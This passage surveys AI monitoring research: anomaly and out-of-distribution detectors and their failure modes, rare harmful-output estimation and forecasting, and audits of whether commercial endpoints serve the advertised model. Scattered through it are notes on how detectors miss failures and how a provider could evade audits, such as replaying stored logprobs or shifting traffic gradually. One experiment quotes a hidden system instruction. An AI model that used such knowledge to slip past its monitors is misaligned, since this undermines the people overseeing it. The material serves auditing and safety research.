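Suppose message lengths are spread evenly between 1 and 100 words. Measured in words, every length has the same density. If an engineer records the logarithm of the length instead, a two-word message has one fiftieth of the density of a 100-word message. Short messages now look unusual, even though the messages are the same and no information has been lost.

Le Lan and Dinh prove that a suitable conversion can give points almost any densities. A conversion can even swap the densities of a normal point and an outlier while leaving the overall distribution unchanged, so the typicality test fails too. We therefore cannot identify anomalies from the exact density alone, without some assumption about what they look like.

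The formula does not apply directly to strings of text, which are discrete, but Le Lan and Dinh note that choices about tokens and categories cause a similar problem. Suppose an assistant explains the refund policy correctly 99% of the time, in 10,000 equally likely wordings, and otherwise returns one fixed error message. Each correct wording has a probability of about 0.0001, while the error message has a probability of 0.01, so a measure based on the probability of exact strings would rank the error message as the most normal answer.

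One remedy is to score each text by the ratio of its density under the reference to its density under a background distribution. Changing the representation multiplies both densities by the same factor, so the ratio stays the same. The relative Mahalanobis distance is a ratio of this kind, because the Mahalanobis distance is, up to constants, the negative log density of a bell-shaped (Gaussian) distribution. This may help explain why subtracting the background improved the results. But choosing a background amounts to guessing what the anomalies will look like. General web text is a sensible choice for spotting unfamiliar genres, but a poor one for spotting an ordinary customer message with a hidden instruction in it.

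### From a score to an alarm

A distance of 25 means little until one knows how often normal texts score that high. A conformal p-value supplies this by ranking the new text among N reference texts that were not used to fit the detector:

p = (1 + number of reference texts that score at least as high) / (N + 1)

If four of 999 reference messages score at least as high as a new one, its p-value is 5/1,000, or 0.005. *SConU* (2025) applies the same calculation to a model's uncertainty about a question, and the system declines to answer when the p-value is too low.

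*Polysemantic Dropout* (2025) notes that if a monitor flags texts with p-values below a threshold, the probability of flagging a normal text is no higher than that threshold. This guarantee holds however bad the score is. With a threshold of 1%, even a random score would keep false alarms to 1%, but it would also catch only about 1% of the anomalies. The guarantee assumes that normal texts still come from the same distribution as the reference texts, so ordinary questions about customs duties could trigger many false alarms after the shop launches abroad. With N reference texts, the p-value also can't fall below 1/(N + 1), so a threshold of one in 10,000 requires at least 10,000 reference texts.

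Very low false-alarm rates matter because real anomalies are rare. Suppose a service receives a million prompts, 100 of them real anomalies, and its detector flags 1% of the normal ones, producing 9,999 false alarms. Even if the detector catches all 100 anomalies, they make up only about 1% of the flagged prompts. At two minutes per prompt, reviewers would need about 340 hours to check everything flagged.

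A stricter threshold raises fewer false alarms but also catches fewer anomalies. Suppose a detector screens a million normal prompts and 100 anomalous ones, and the scores of the two groups follow bell curves of equal width. Suppose also that its AUROC is 0.95, which would be a strong result in most papers. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it catches 50 of the anomalies and raises 10,000 false alarms. Lowering the rate to 0.01% cuts the false alarms to 100, but the detector then catches only eight anomalies.

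### Tests on newer models

More recent tests have found other ways a good AUROC can mislead. Saghir (2026), in *Useful Features, Backward Scores*, applied several detectors to the internal states of Qwen3-0.6B, a small language model, as it read different inputs. One detector separated spam from ordinary text messages with an AUROC of 0.919, but this fell to 0.530 when the two groups were matched by length. The detector seems to have relied mostly on length, although matching by length also discards messages whose lengths are found in only one group.

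Even after matching for length, some detectors ranked texts backwards. A distance from non-hateful tweets had an AUROC of 0.444 at detecting hateful ones, so it rated hateful tweets as slightly more normal. The features did contain useful information, because a classifier trained on labelled examples reached 0.644 with the same features. The centre of the hateful group was farther from the reference, but the group was tightly bunched. In general,

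average squared distance = squared distance of the group's centre + spread within the group

If ordinary tweets have a variance of 9, their average squared distance from their own centre is 9. Hateful tweets with a variance of 4, centred at a distance of 1 from that point, average only 5, so a detector that uses this distance would on average rate them as less unusual than ordinary tweets. Saghir found the same reversal with toxic chats and ironic tweets, but not with spam or jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training). Ten earlier evaluations showed no further clear reversals, so the problem is not universal. However, a team needs labelled anomalies to find out whether its detector has this problem.

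Distance scores can still usefully supplement other monitors. *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs* (2026) combined perplexity and Mahalanobis distance with a guard model, which classifies text as safe or unsafe. The combination caught 7 percentage points more of the failures on average. On some test sets, including those for deceptive use of software functions and insecure code, every method caught less than 20% of failures.

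Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *SHIFT-JEV*, tested whether unfamiliar inputs lead to wrong answers. They studied models that choose from a fixed list of options, such as the department that should handle a customer's message. Their monitor records four kinds of signal for each decision:

- how uncertain the model is, based on the probabilities it gives the options
- how much probability it puts on valid options rather than other text
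- whether its choice changes when the options are reordered (for the smaller of their two main models only)
- the nearest-neighbour distance between the input and a set of familiar inputs

Distance was almost useless for predicting errors. A risk score based only on distance had an AUROC of 0.54 with Qwen3-0.6B and 0.50 with Qwen3-4B, while scores based on the model's uncertainty reached about 0.75 and 0.80. The models handled some unfamiliar requests well, and confidently gave wrong answers to some knowledge questions that resembled familiar ones. Saeed and colleagues therefore left distance out of the risk score and used it only to recognise the type of input. Using it this way made little difference to how often the error rate exceeded its target.

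Distance worked much better for detecting that a whole stream of inputs had changed. In each test, 200 familiar inputs were followed by 200 from a changed source. The monitor tracked the distances with CUSUM, a method that adds up small deviations over time. When the source switched completely to a new subject, or to requests that often fitted none of the options, the monitor detected the change at least 97% of the time, typically within about a dozen inputs.

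It almost never detected changes in only the proportions of familiar topics, because each input still looked normal. A chi-squared test on the model's chosen answers detected 95% of these changes with the smaller model and 99% with the larger one, after about 36 inputs. Its false alarm rates were 6% and 10%, above the 5% target. The changes it detected were fairly harmless, since accuracy stayed at or above its usual level with the smaller model and fell only slightly with the larger one.

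Another proposal, mechanistic anomaly detection, calls an output anomalous when the explanation of the model's normal behaviour does not account for it. For example, a shop's AI assistant might normally confirm a payment because it has read "paid" in the order database. If it gave the same confirmation because a customer's message told it to, the words would look normal but the usual explanation would not apply. Nobody has complete explanations for large models, so researchers use statistical patterns in the models' internal activity instead. Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, tried many such features and scoring rules on models with deliberately introduced quirks. Some detectors worked very well on some tasks, but none worked across all models and tasks. They conclude that the approach may suit low-stakes uses, but that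 high-stakes uses probably need better detectors and tests.

### Outputs too rare to sample

Detectors can flag only outputs that have already appeared. If a harmful output has a one-in-a-million chance per request, 10,000 test requests have only a 1% chance of producing it, but ten million real requests will produce it about ten times. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026) warn in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* that, because models are used at such scale, these events are likely to matter after release even if nobody saw them during development.

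Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, studied how to estimate the probability of a rare output without waiting for it to occur. They used tiny models with one, two or four layers and estimated how often a random input would make a given token the model's top prediction. The inputs came from eight precisely defined distributions, such as random strings of hexadecimal characters. They selected tokens with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, and established the true values by running each model on about 4.3 billion inputs. Each estimation method could run the model only 65,536 times.

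Their most successful approach was importance sampling, which draws inputs from a different distribution, q, that makes the event more common, then corrects for the change:

P(event) = average over inputs from q of [p(x)/q(x)] × (1 if the event occurs, otherwise 0)

Suppose a model fails whenever a prompt contains a code word, and only then, and one in a million prompts contains it. A tester could put the code word in half of the test prompts and weight each failure by 0.000001/0.5, or two in a million. Half of the tests fail, so the estimated failure rate is one in a million.

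This works only if the tester can find inputs that trigger the event, which may be very difficult. Wu and Hilton therefore also tried extrapolating from the model's internal activity. Their method splits each internal vector into two uncorrelated parts, then combines every first part with every second part. This turns 65,536 real vectors into about 4.3 billion artificial ones, some of which may produce the rare token. The method did better than ordinary sampling but worse than importance sampling.

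*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found that this ranking depended partly on how the estimates are scored. Wu and Hilton had adjusted each method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities, which nobody would have in practice. Importance sampling often found no triggering input and returned an estimate of zero. The extrapolation method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events.

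Parulekar and Liu developed an alternative that breaks a rare event into a chain of more common ones. For example, a one-in-a-million event can be six successive one-in-ten steps. The method's estimates were closer to the truth on average but varied more. It usually performed better when overestimates and underestimates counted about equally, while the older extrapolation method performed better when underestimates counted much more. A safety team might reasonably prefer the method that tends to overestimate.

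All these experiments concern single tokens and artificial inputs, and nobody can specify the distribution of real users' prompts as precisely as that of artificial ones. But for a fixed prompt, importance sampling also works on complete answers. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) used it to estimate the probability of a harmful answer from 1,000 samples. For most prompts, the result matched an estimate from 10,000 ordinary samples.

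### Forecasting from a small test

A test may still omit the most dangerous prompts. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) found that language models' failures on templated maths problems came disproportionately from a small subset of inputs, and persisted when the models were given the same inputs again.

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict how bad the worst prompt will be in a much larger set. They start with each prompt's elicitation probability p, the chance that a randomly sampled answer to it shows the unwanted behaviour. This can be measurable even if no sampled answer has shown the behaviour, because the model's log probabilities reveal how likely a particular harmful answer is. They convert it to a score,

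ψ = −log(−log p)

and use a result from extreme value theory, the statistics of maximums. For many distributions, the logarithm of the share of prompts scoring above ψ is close to a straight line when ψ is high:

log P(score > ψ) ≈ aψ + b

They fit the line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it. Suppose the line gives an elicitation probability of 10⁻⁸ for the worst prompt in 100 and 10⁻⁴ for the worst in 1,000. The exponent halves with each tenfold increase in the number of prompts, so the forecast is 10⁻² for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 10⁻¹ for the worst in 100,000.

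Jones and colleagues tested the method on older Claude models, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. The average error was a factor of about 50, so some of the misses must have been very large. The method underestimated the risk in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

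Most of these forecasts estimated the probability of one exact harmful sentence, so they did not count other wordings of the same instructions. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled complete answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a revealing keyword. The forecasts were correct 75% of the time about when the worst prompt would succeed in more than half of attempts.

A service can also face a high total risk without having any especially dangerous prompt. If each of n prompts receives one answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

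1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ)

With a million prompts that each have a one-in-a-million chance, this comes to about 63%.

The forecasts rely on the test prompts and the real prompts coming from the same distribution. This is a serious limitation when a product's users change or attackers adapt their prompts to whatever works. Jones and colleagues suggest updating the forecasts continuously from live traffic, which would reduce the problem, but they did not test how well the method works when the distribution shifts.

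## Testing whether a model has changed by comparing its answers

An auditor can test whether a model has changed by sending it a fixed set of prompts and comparing the answers with a reference sample. The reference answers can come from the same service at an earlier date, or from a trusted copy of the model, such as published weights the auditor runs independently. The comparison needs only the text of the answers, so it works on almost any commercial service.

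### Model Equality Testing

Gao and colleagues call their version of this comparison Model Equality Testing. It has four steps:

1. Choose a set of prompts, and fix the temperature, the maximum length and the other sampling settings.
2. Draw several answers to each prompt from the reference model and from the endpoint.
3. Estimate the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) between the two samples, comparing only answers to the same prompt.
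4. Calculate how often chance alone would produce an estimate at least this large.

The standard experiment used 25 short Wikipedia extracts in five languages as prompts, and the model continued each one for up to 50 tokens at a temperature of 1. The test used 250 answers from each side of the comparison, an average of ten per prompt.

For the last step, an auditor who has the reference model can draw two samples from it, compute the MMD between them, and repeat this many times to see how large the MMD gets when both samples come from the same model. This takes many extra answers. An auditor can instead use the permutation test, which needs no new answers. The two procedures had similar power.

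Gao and colleagues got their best results when they calculated MMD with the Hamming kernel:

k(y, y′) = Σᵢ 1{yᵢ = y′ᵢ}

It adds one for every position at which the two answers have the same token. Suppose the reference model answers "the cat sat" and "the cat ran", while the endpoint answers "a dog sat" and "a dog ran". The two reference answers agree in two positions, and so do the endpoint's two answers. Between the samples, the two "sat" answers agree in one position, as do the two "ran" answers, and the other two pairs don't agree anywhere, so the average is 0.5. The estimate is therefore

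2 + 2 − 2 × 0.5 = 3

A kernel based on exact matching gives 1 for identical answers and 0 for all others, so if no answer appeared more than once across the two samples, its estimate would be zero. The Hamming kernel does better on small samples because it can use partial overlap between answers. On the Wikipedia prompts, the Hamming test detected 4-bit compression of the weights 93% of the time, compared with 5% for exact matching.

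Four answers are still too few for a useful p-value. There are only three ways to split them into two pairs, which give estimates of 3, 0 and −3, so the p-value for the example is one third. With ten answers on each side, there are more than 92,000 ways to split them evenly.

The Hamming kernel cannot distinguish every pair of distributions, because it compares each position separately. Suppose an assistant answers a question with "Yes, allowed" half the time and "No, forbidden" the other half. After an update, it answers "Yes, forbidden" and "No, allowed" equally often. Each word is still as common in each position as before, so the true Hamming distance is zero, even though every answer now contradicts itself. Exact matching would soon detect this change, because the answers are short. The kernel can also make a trivial change look large. Putting "well" in front of "the cat sat" moves every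 word along by one, so the two versions don't match in any position.

### Which changes the test detects

Gao and colleagues measured the test's power against changes that a provider might make without telling its customers. One is quantization, which stores the weights with fewer bits to save memory. Another is watermarking, which adds a hidden statistical pattern to the text so that someone can later identify its source. With an average of ten answers per prompt, the median power was 77.4%, but it varied greatly between models:

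| Model | Watermark | 4-bit weights | 8-bit weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 100% | 93% | 79% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62% | 100% | 8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 97% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral 7B | 72% | 89% | 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43% | 12% | 6% |

The test had a false alarm rate of about 5% and essentially could not detect 8-bit weights in Gemma 2 9B. It was also weak at telling 16-bit weights (fp16) from the original 32-bit weights, and improved only slowly with more answers. With enough answers, some of the other tests detected the change to 16-bit weights every time, which suggests that this change affects combinations of tokens more than their frequency at each position.

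The test could detect fine-tuning, the further training of a finished model on new examples. When Llama 3 8B was trained on a single pass through 1,000 programming examples, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though the prompts were still Wikipedia extracts. So an auditor may not need to guess what a provider has trained a model to do in order to detect a change.

These experiments compared tokens, but many services return only finished text, and different models divide text into tokens differently. Real audits therefore usually compare characters, which makes small changes harder to detect. For Llama 3 8B, the test's power to detect 4-bit weights fell from 93% to 38%, but rose to nearly 100% with 50 answers per prompt. Replacing one model with another was easier to detect. The test detected every swap between model families and about three quarters of swaps between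 some closely related Llama models.

Cai, Shi and colleagues (2025) were less optimistic in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?*, finding that the test's power against 8-bit versions of smaller models was below 20%. The test has even less power if a provider sends only some requests to a cheaper model, because the mixture of answers is closer to the reference.

They also trained classifiers to tell whether a single answer came from an original model or a quantized copy. Across four models and two kinds of 8-bit weights, accuracy was between 48.7% and 51.7%, no better than guessing. A difference too slight to identify in any one answer can still be clear across 250, so this result is consistent with the high power that Gao and colleagues found for the larger Llama models.

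### Word counts and sentiment

A monitor can also compare simple features of the text. *You've Changed* (Dima, Foulds and colleagues, 2025) measured properties such as word count, sentiment, vocabulary range and the use of formal language, then compared the distribution of each with a Kolmogorov-Smirnov test. Some were psycholinguistic scores, which use word choice to estimate traits such as the writer's confidence or honesty.

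Testing many features raises the chance of a false alarm. One remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the p-value threshold by the number of tests. With ten features and an overall threshold of 5%, at least one feature needs a p-value below 0.5%. Another is Fisher's method, which combines the p-values of k independent tests into one statistic,

Ψ = −2 Σᵢ ln pᵢ

and compares it with a chi-squared distribution with 2k degrees of freedom. This can detect several small shifts that would not be convincing separately, but it gives too many false alarms if the features are correlated.

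Dima and colleagues had five OpenAI models write fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, 22,000 texts per model. Word count and the share of long words were among the best features for telling the models apart, while readability and the use of common verbs were less reliable.

They then tested how well the features detected a gradual replacement of one model by its successor. With 11,000 texts in each collection, word count detected a 3-point increase in the new model's share 97% of the time, but never detected a 2-point increase. Sentiment was the next best feature. An embedding reduced to a single number detected only half of the 10-point increases. The two collections in each comparison seem to have had most of their texts in common, which would explain why detection fell abruptly from 97% to zero. If they had shared no texts, the detection rate would probably have fallen more gradually.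 The samples were also much larger than the 250 answers in Gao and colleagues' tests, and all five models are obsolete.

In another experiment, Llama 3 70B wrote book reviews with the line "You are the darkest and saddest LLM ever" added to its instructions, preceded by a request to ignore it. Individual reviews still looked normal, but across 3,000 of them the average sentiment fell from 0.58 to 0.42 on a scale from −1 to 1 (p ≈ 5 × 10⁻²⁶). Telling the model that it was the "brightest and happiest" also lowered the average, to 0.48. The test could therefore detect hidden instructions, but the direction of the shift did not reliably show what they were.

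### Audits of commercial endpoints

In summer 2024, Gao and colleagues audited 31 endpoints from nine providers, each claiming to serve one of four Llama models. A provider could reasonably run the weights at 32-bit or 16-bit precision, so the team counted an endpoint as different only if its answers differed from those of both versions. They ran each test ten times with a 1% threshold, and an endpoint failed if at least half of the runs found a difference.

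Eleven endpoints failed: all four from Amazon, all four from the AI company Perplexity, two from Groq and one from Fireworks. Two of the eleven failed in only 58% and 59% of runs, while an endpoint from Replicate failed in 48% and was counted as passing, so a slightly different cut-off would have changed the count. Percy Liang, one of the three researchers, co-founded Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The paper discloses this and states that no provider saw the results before publication.

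The market has changed a great deal since that audit, and newer audits cover other models. In *Forty Questions*, Parikh (2026) tested 96 endpoints of 13 open-weight models through OpenRouter in October 2026. He asked each endpoint 96 questions, such as "Name a color", four times each, and required one-word answers. He then worked out which of 94 known models was most likely to have given those answers. The result matched the advertised model for 92 of the 96 endpoints.

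One of the four exceptions was advertised as Llama 4 Maverick, but its answers matched those of Google's Gemma 4. It also called itself Gemma 4 when asked, and the number of tokens it billed for was exactly what Gemma 4 would use for the same messages. The provider replied that it was serving Meta's official model but did not address the token counts. The endpoint had disappeared from OpenRouter by 20 October. Another exception, sold as Kimi K2.5, was probably the right model with its reasoning mode turned off, since other providers' copies gave similar answers with reasoning off. Parikh could not determine what the remaining two were serving.

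Identifying the nearest known model is a looser test than checking for equal distributions, so this result doesn't show that providers have become more honest since 2024. Parikh also compared each endpoint with other providers' copies of the same model, which is closer to the 2024 audit. That test flagged 22 endpoints, and 18 of them still matched the advertised model.

Stricter tests can fail nearly every endpoint. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied Model Equality Testing to nine OpenRouter endpoints, and eight failed. They also cite a survey of companies that resell access to leading models, in which 11 of 24 endpoints failed an identity check. One of the 11 was GLM-4-9B, a small open-weight model, sold as GPT-5.

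*Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?* (2026) proposes a test for checking resellers that needs 50 answers to each of five prompts. In trials with 16 models, the test clearly distinguished all 240 possible substitutions from honest service, including those within the same model family. The trials replaced the model completely, so they do not establish how well the test detects quantization.

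### How far apart honest deployments can be

Two providers can run the same weights and still produce different answers. Cai and colleagues sent 100 prompts to commercial copies of Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, with the temperature set to zero. The answers never exactly matched those from the copies the researchers ran themselves. The researchers attribute this to small variations in GPU arithmetic and differences in providers' software.

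*One Token Is Enough* (Bruckner, 2026) measured the distance between distributions of one-word answers on a scale from 0 (identical) to 1 (no overlap). The typical distance was 0.14 between two halves of one model's answers, 0.23 between the same model from two providers, and 0.46 between two different models. In ten of 34 comparisons, two providers' copies of one model were farther apart than the closest 5% of pairs of different models. Nobody outside the companies knows whether all of these copies were genuine, so the figures may overstate how much honest deployments vary.

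Hidden instructions are a common source of variation. Wang and colleagues tested 75 OpenRouter endpoints, comparing the number of input tokens each one reported with the number the model's official prompt format should produce. The counts differed for 44% of the endpoints, in some cases because the provider had added its own instructions.

To measure the effect of such additions, they ran five small models on their own computers and changed only the system message, the instructions that come before the user's prompt. Model Equality Testing reported a difference in 10 of 15 comparisons. For three of the five models, it reported a difference even when the system message was a single space.

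Wang and colleagues count these results as false alarms because the weights had not changed. But the test compares distributions of answers, and those probably had changed. A developer whose product depends on the answers may want to know about the added instructions, but the same alarm would mislead a customer who only wants to check that the provider is running the advertised weights.

For that customer, they propose giving the model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendar services, and recording which one it chooses. There are only a few possible choices, so exact matching works well. With 20 tasks and 50 attempts at each, the method distinguished all 630 pairs of models they tried, and gave only one false alarm in the 15 comparisons with altered system messages. It flagged two of the nine commercial endpoints. It works only with models that can use tools, and it could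 miss a change that affected only the model's writing.

A tester can instead compare the endpoint with a range of legitimate deployments, as Gao and colleagues did with their two levels of precision. *API-TAIL* (2026) argues that the range should also include different temperatures, token cut-offs, default instructions and serving software, which providers rarely document. A wider range reduces false accusations but makes real substitutions harder to detect.

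### What a rejection leaves open

A rejection does not identify the cause of the difference. *When Is the Same Model Not the Same Service?* (2026) lists quantization, fine-tuning, watermarks, added safety filters, rewritten prompts, changed sampling settings and internal routing to related models as possible differences behind one model name. Some of these are easy to mistake for a new model. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, changing the sampling temperature from 1 to 0.5 or 1.5 led to a rejection at least 97% of the time.

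Auditors can narrow down the cause with further checks, as Parikh did with token counts and reasoning settings. Cai and colleagues conclude that no test of this kind is reliable against a provider determined to evade it. They suggest running models in a trusted execution environment, a protected part of the hardware that can prove which software and weights it is using. In their test with 64 simultaneous requests, using this environment reduced total output by less than 3%, but customers can rely on it only if the provider offers it.

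An auditor can judge whether a difference is large enough to matter by comparing the MMD estimate with known differences. Perplexity's version of Llama 3 8B was 0.03 away from Meta's weights, about as far as OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo. That is a substantial difference for a service sold as Llama 3 8B.

Even a large difference need not mean worse answers. Gao and colleagues measured how often each version of Llama 3.1 8B solved 20 programming problems:

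| Version | Audit result on these problems | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|
| Meta's weights, 32-bit | reference | 67% |
| Meta's weights, 16-bit | reference | 39% |
| Azure | passed | 72% |
| Together | passed | 66% |
| Fireworks | failed | 68% |
| Amazon | failed | 52% |
| Groq | failed | 26% |
| Perplexity | failed | 6% |

Fireworks' and Perplexity's endpoints both failed the audit, but Fireworks' solved slightly more problems than the 32-bit reference, while Perplexity's solved almost none. Across all the versions compared, larger distances tended to go with larger differences in accuracy, but distance explained only about 39% of the variation, and the less familiar version was sometimes more accurate.

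Passing the audit also doesn't prove that an endpoint performs well. The model solved far fewer problems with 16-bit weights than with 32-bit weights. Because the audit treated both as legitimate references, an endpoint running at 16 bits would nearly always have passed. The test used only 20 problems, so the gap may not be typical of programming in general.

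## Cheaper change detection from a single token

Comparing full answers is expensive for an auditor who tests hundreds of endpoints every hour. Two methods from a research group in Rennes, France, cut the cost by requesting only one output token per query. Logprob tracking uses the log probabilities (logprobs) that some services return with that token. Border input tracking needs only the returned text, but the auditor must find prompts for which the model's two most likely first tokens have nearly equal scores.

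### Logprob tracking

A service that supports logprobs usually lists them for the 5 to 20 likeliest tokens, including those the sampler did not pick. Chauvin and colleagues send the single letter "x", request one token of output and record this list. They repeat the request N times in each of two periods, then average each token's logprob within each period. The test statistic is the average gap between the two sets of averages:

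S = (1/n) Σᵢ |āᵢ⁽¹⁾ − āᵢ⁽²⁾|

Here n is the number of different tokens across all the lists, and āᵢ⁽¹⁾ and āᵢ⁽²⁾ are token i's average logprobs in the two periods. A token missing from a list gets the lowest logprob on that list, since its true logprob cannot be higher. A permutation test then gives the p-value.

Suppose three tokens have average logprobs of −0.40, −1.60 and −2.90 in April, and −0.55, −1.45 and −2.60 in May. Then

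S = (0.15 + 0.15 + 0.30)/3 = 0.20

The probability of the most likely token has fallen from 67% to 58%. An auditor who could only count how often that token appeared would need about 420 answers from each month for an 80% chance of detecting the fall. For an auditor who can read the token's logprob, ten requests a month are more than enough if the logprob varies by only about 0.05 between requests.

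The lists differ slightly between identical requests, because the other requests in a batch affect the arithmetic. Thinking Machines found that changes in batch size, caused by changing server load, matter more than the unpredictable order in which parallel processor cores finish their work (Willison, 2025). Successive requests may also go to different GPUs. An auditor therefore can't just check whether two lists are identical.

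### How small a change it can detect

Chauvin and colleagues built TinyChange, a benchmark that makes 58 altered copies of a model. Some copies are trained further for 1 to 512 steps, with one real GPT-4 conversation per step. Others have weights removed, from about one in a thousand to all of them, or have random noise added to their weights. The researchers applied the benchmark to five open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, and mixed their test prompts with other traffic so that the logprobs would fluctuate as they do on a busy server.

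They compared logprob tracking with Model Equality Testing and with a simple check of accuracy on 100 algebra questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark. Each comparison used ten responses per prompt from the original model and ten from the altered copy:

| Method | Average AUC | Smallest share of removed weights it detected well (AUC of at least 0.9) | Cost per endpoint per year |
|---|---|---|---|
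| Logprob tracking | 0.915 | 0.1% or less | $0.14 |
| Algebra questions | 0.878 | 6% | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 | 50% | $146 |

Logprob tracking has a higher average AUC than the algebra questions, but the difference is within the margin of error (the 95% confidence intervals are 0.864 to 0.958 and 0.802 to 0.944, respectively). The difference in cost is much clearer. All three costs use GPT-4.1 prices and assume that the auditor sends each prompt once an hour, so collecting ten new responses after a change takes ten hours.

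The choice of prompt made little difference. Chauvin and colleagues tried 16 prompts of up to 33 tokens, and the longest raised the AUC by only about 0.01 over "x". This is probably because fine-tuning and quantization usually change all of a model's weights, which affects its replies even to unrelated prompts.

No method detected LoRA well. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights. In one of the models, 256 steps of LoRA moved the weights about as far as a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. But the benchmark used the same very low learning rate for both, and developers usually set a higher one for LoRA, so real LoRA updates may be easier to detect.

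### Tracking 189 endpoints

Chauvin and colleagues tracked 189 commercial endpoints in 2025, using a stricter alarm rule than a low p-value. Every hour, they compared the latest 24 responses from each endpoint with the 24 before them. They reported a change if S was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its average over the last 100 values. The 12-deviation condition prevents alarms on endpoints whose logprobs always fluctuate a lot.

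An S of 1.0 is a large shift, in which the listed tokens' probabilities have typically risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. The example above, with an S of 0.20, would not trigger an alarm, and many of the small changes in TinyChange probably wouldn't either. A provider that moved its traffic to a new model over several weeks could also avoid an alarm, because each day's responses would look much like the previous day's.

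The 37 suspected changes affected 29 endpoints from seven providers. The combined tracking time was 42.8 years, which gives 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, at 2.2, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints had no changes in a combined 6.9 years. Two of the 37 appeared on both the free and paid versions of the same model, so they are probably duplicates. On one Chutes endpoint, the text of the tokens changed but their probabilities did not, which suggests a superficial change to the tokenizer.

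The method depends on providers returning logprobs for very short replies. In September 2025, OpenAI began requiring at least 16 output tokens from its GPT-4.1 models when accessed through OpenRouter, though not on its own API. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also store the old logprobs for the prompt "x" and keep returning them. Longer and more varied prompts would make this harder but cost the auditor more.

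### Prompts with a tied answer

Fewer than a quarter of the OpenRouter endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach returned logprobs. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method for the rest, Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT). A border input is a prompt for which two or more tokens are tied, or nearly tied, for the highest score.

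If two tokens' scores differ by Δ and all other tokens are far behind, the softmax formula gives the leading token a probability of

1 / (1 + exp(−Δ/T))

where T is the temperature. Suppose the two scores are equal, so each token appears half the time, and a small update then moves them 0.05 apart. At a temperature of 1, the leading token's probability rises only to 51%, and an auditor would need about 25,000 answers from each version of the model to have an 80% chance of detecting the change. At a temperature of 0.01, it rises to 99.3%, and a handful of answers would reveal the change.

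For most prompts, a low temperature has the opposite effect. If one token leads by 2 and the update reduces its lead to 1.95, the model will practically always output that token at a temperature of 0.01, before and after the update.

Chauvin and colleagues prove a general version of this result. Let h be the direction in which an update moves the model's weights, and let J be the matrix that records how quickly each token's score changes as the weights move. For small updates, a signal-to-noise ratio determines how easy the change is to detect:

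SNR²(h) = (1/T²) hᵀJᵀ Σ(p) J h, where Σ(p) = diag(p) − ppᵀ

Here p is the list of token probabilities at temperature T. The product Jh lists how far the update moves each token's score. The rest of the formula calculates the variance of those movements, weighting each token by its probability, and divides it by T². With a false alarm rate of α, the best possible test misses the change with a probability that approaches

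Φ(z − s × SNR)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution, z is the value that a standard normal variable exceeds with probability α, and s is the size of the update multiplied by the square root of the number of answers.

Let k be the number of tokens that share the highest score. As the temperature approaches zero:

- if k = 1, SNR² → 0
- if k ≥ 2, SNR² → ∞ for almost every direction h

Chauvin and colleagues call this a phase transition. When a single token has the highest score, the probabilities of all the others shrink exponentially as the temperature falls, so the variance falls to zero faster than T². When two tokens are tied for the highest score, each keeps a probability of one half, so the variance stays the same while T² shrinks. The exceptions are updates that move all the tied scores by exactly the same amount.

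Exact ties between scores occur because computers store the scores with limited precision. With unlimited precision, they would almost never occur. Small fluctuations in the arithmetic can also put either of two nearly tied tokens ahead, so a border input can give different answers even at a temperature of zero.

### Finding the prompts and using them

B3IT has an initialization stage and a detection stage. During initialization, the auditor sends many very short prompts, usually one token long, three times each at the lowest available temperature. Any prompt that produces at least two different first tokens counts as a border input. If one prompt in 100 has two equally likely first tokens, finding each one takes about 400 requests. The auditor then samples each chosen prompt 50 times to get a reference distribution.

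During detection, the auditor sends the same prompts again. In the simplest version of the test, a change has occurred if any token appears in one sample but not in the other. Suppose a tied prompt has been giving "Yes" and "The" equally often. If nothing has changed, the probability that ten new requests all return "Yes" is

(1/2)¹⁰ = 1/1,024

If the tie still holds, the probability that all ten return the same token is 1/512, so ten identical answers are strong evidence that it has broken. The evidence is much weaker if the two tokens were not equally likely to begin with. If "Yes" had appeared 90% of the time, ten in a row would occur by chance about 35% of the time.

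To keep costs down, Chauvin and colleagues collect only three new answers to each of five prompts. Three answers to an evenly tied prompt are all the same a quarter of the time, so the simplest test would often raise false alarms. They instead average the total variation distance over the five prompts. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the tokens' old and new shares. Three identical answers to an evenly tied prompt give a distance of 0.5. If nothing has changed, the chance that all five prompts give three identical answers is (1/4)⁵, again 1/1,024.

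In TinyChange tests on nine models, this version of B3IT had an AUC of 0.90 and would cost about $2.20 a year at GPT-4.1 prices. The next best text-only method, Model Equality Testing at a temperature of zero, scored 0.61 at a similar cost and reached 0.88 only at $67 a year. B3IT could also detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, with an AUC of 0.87.

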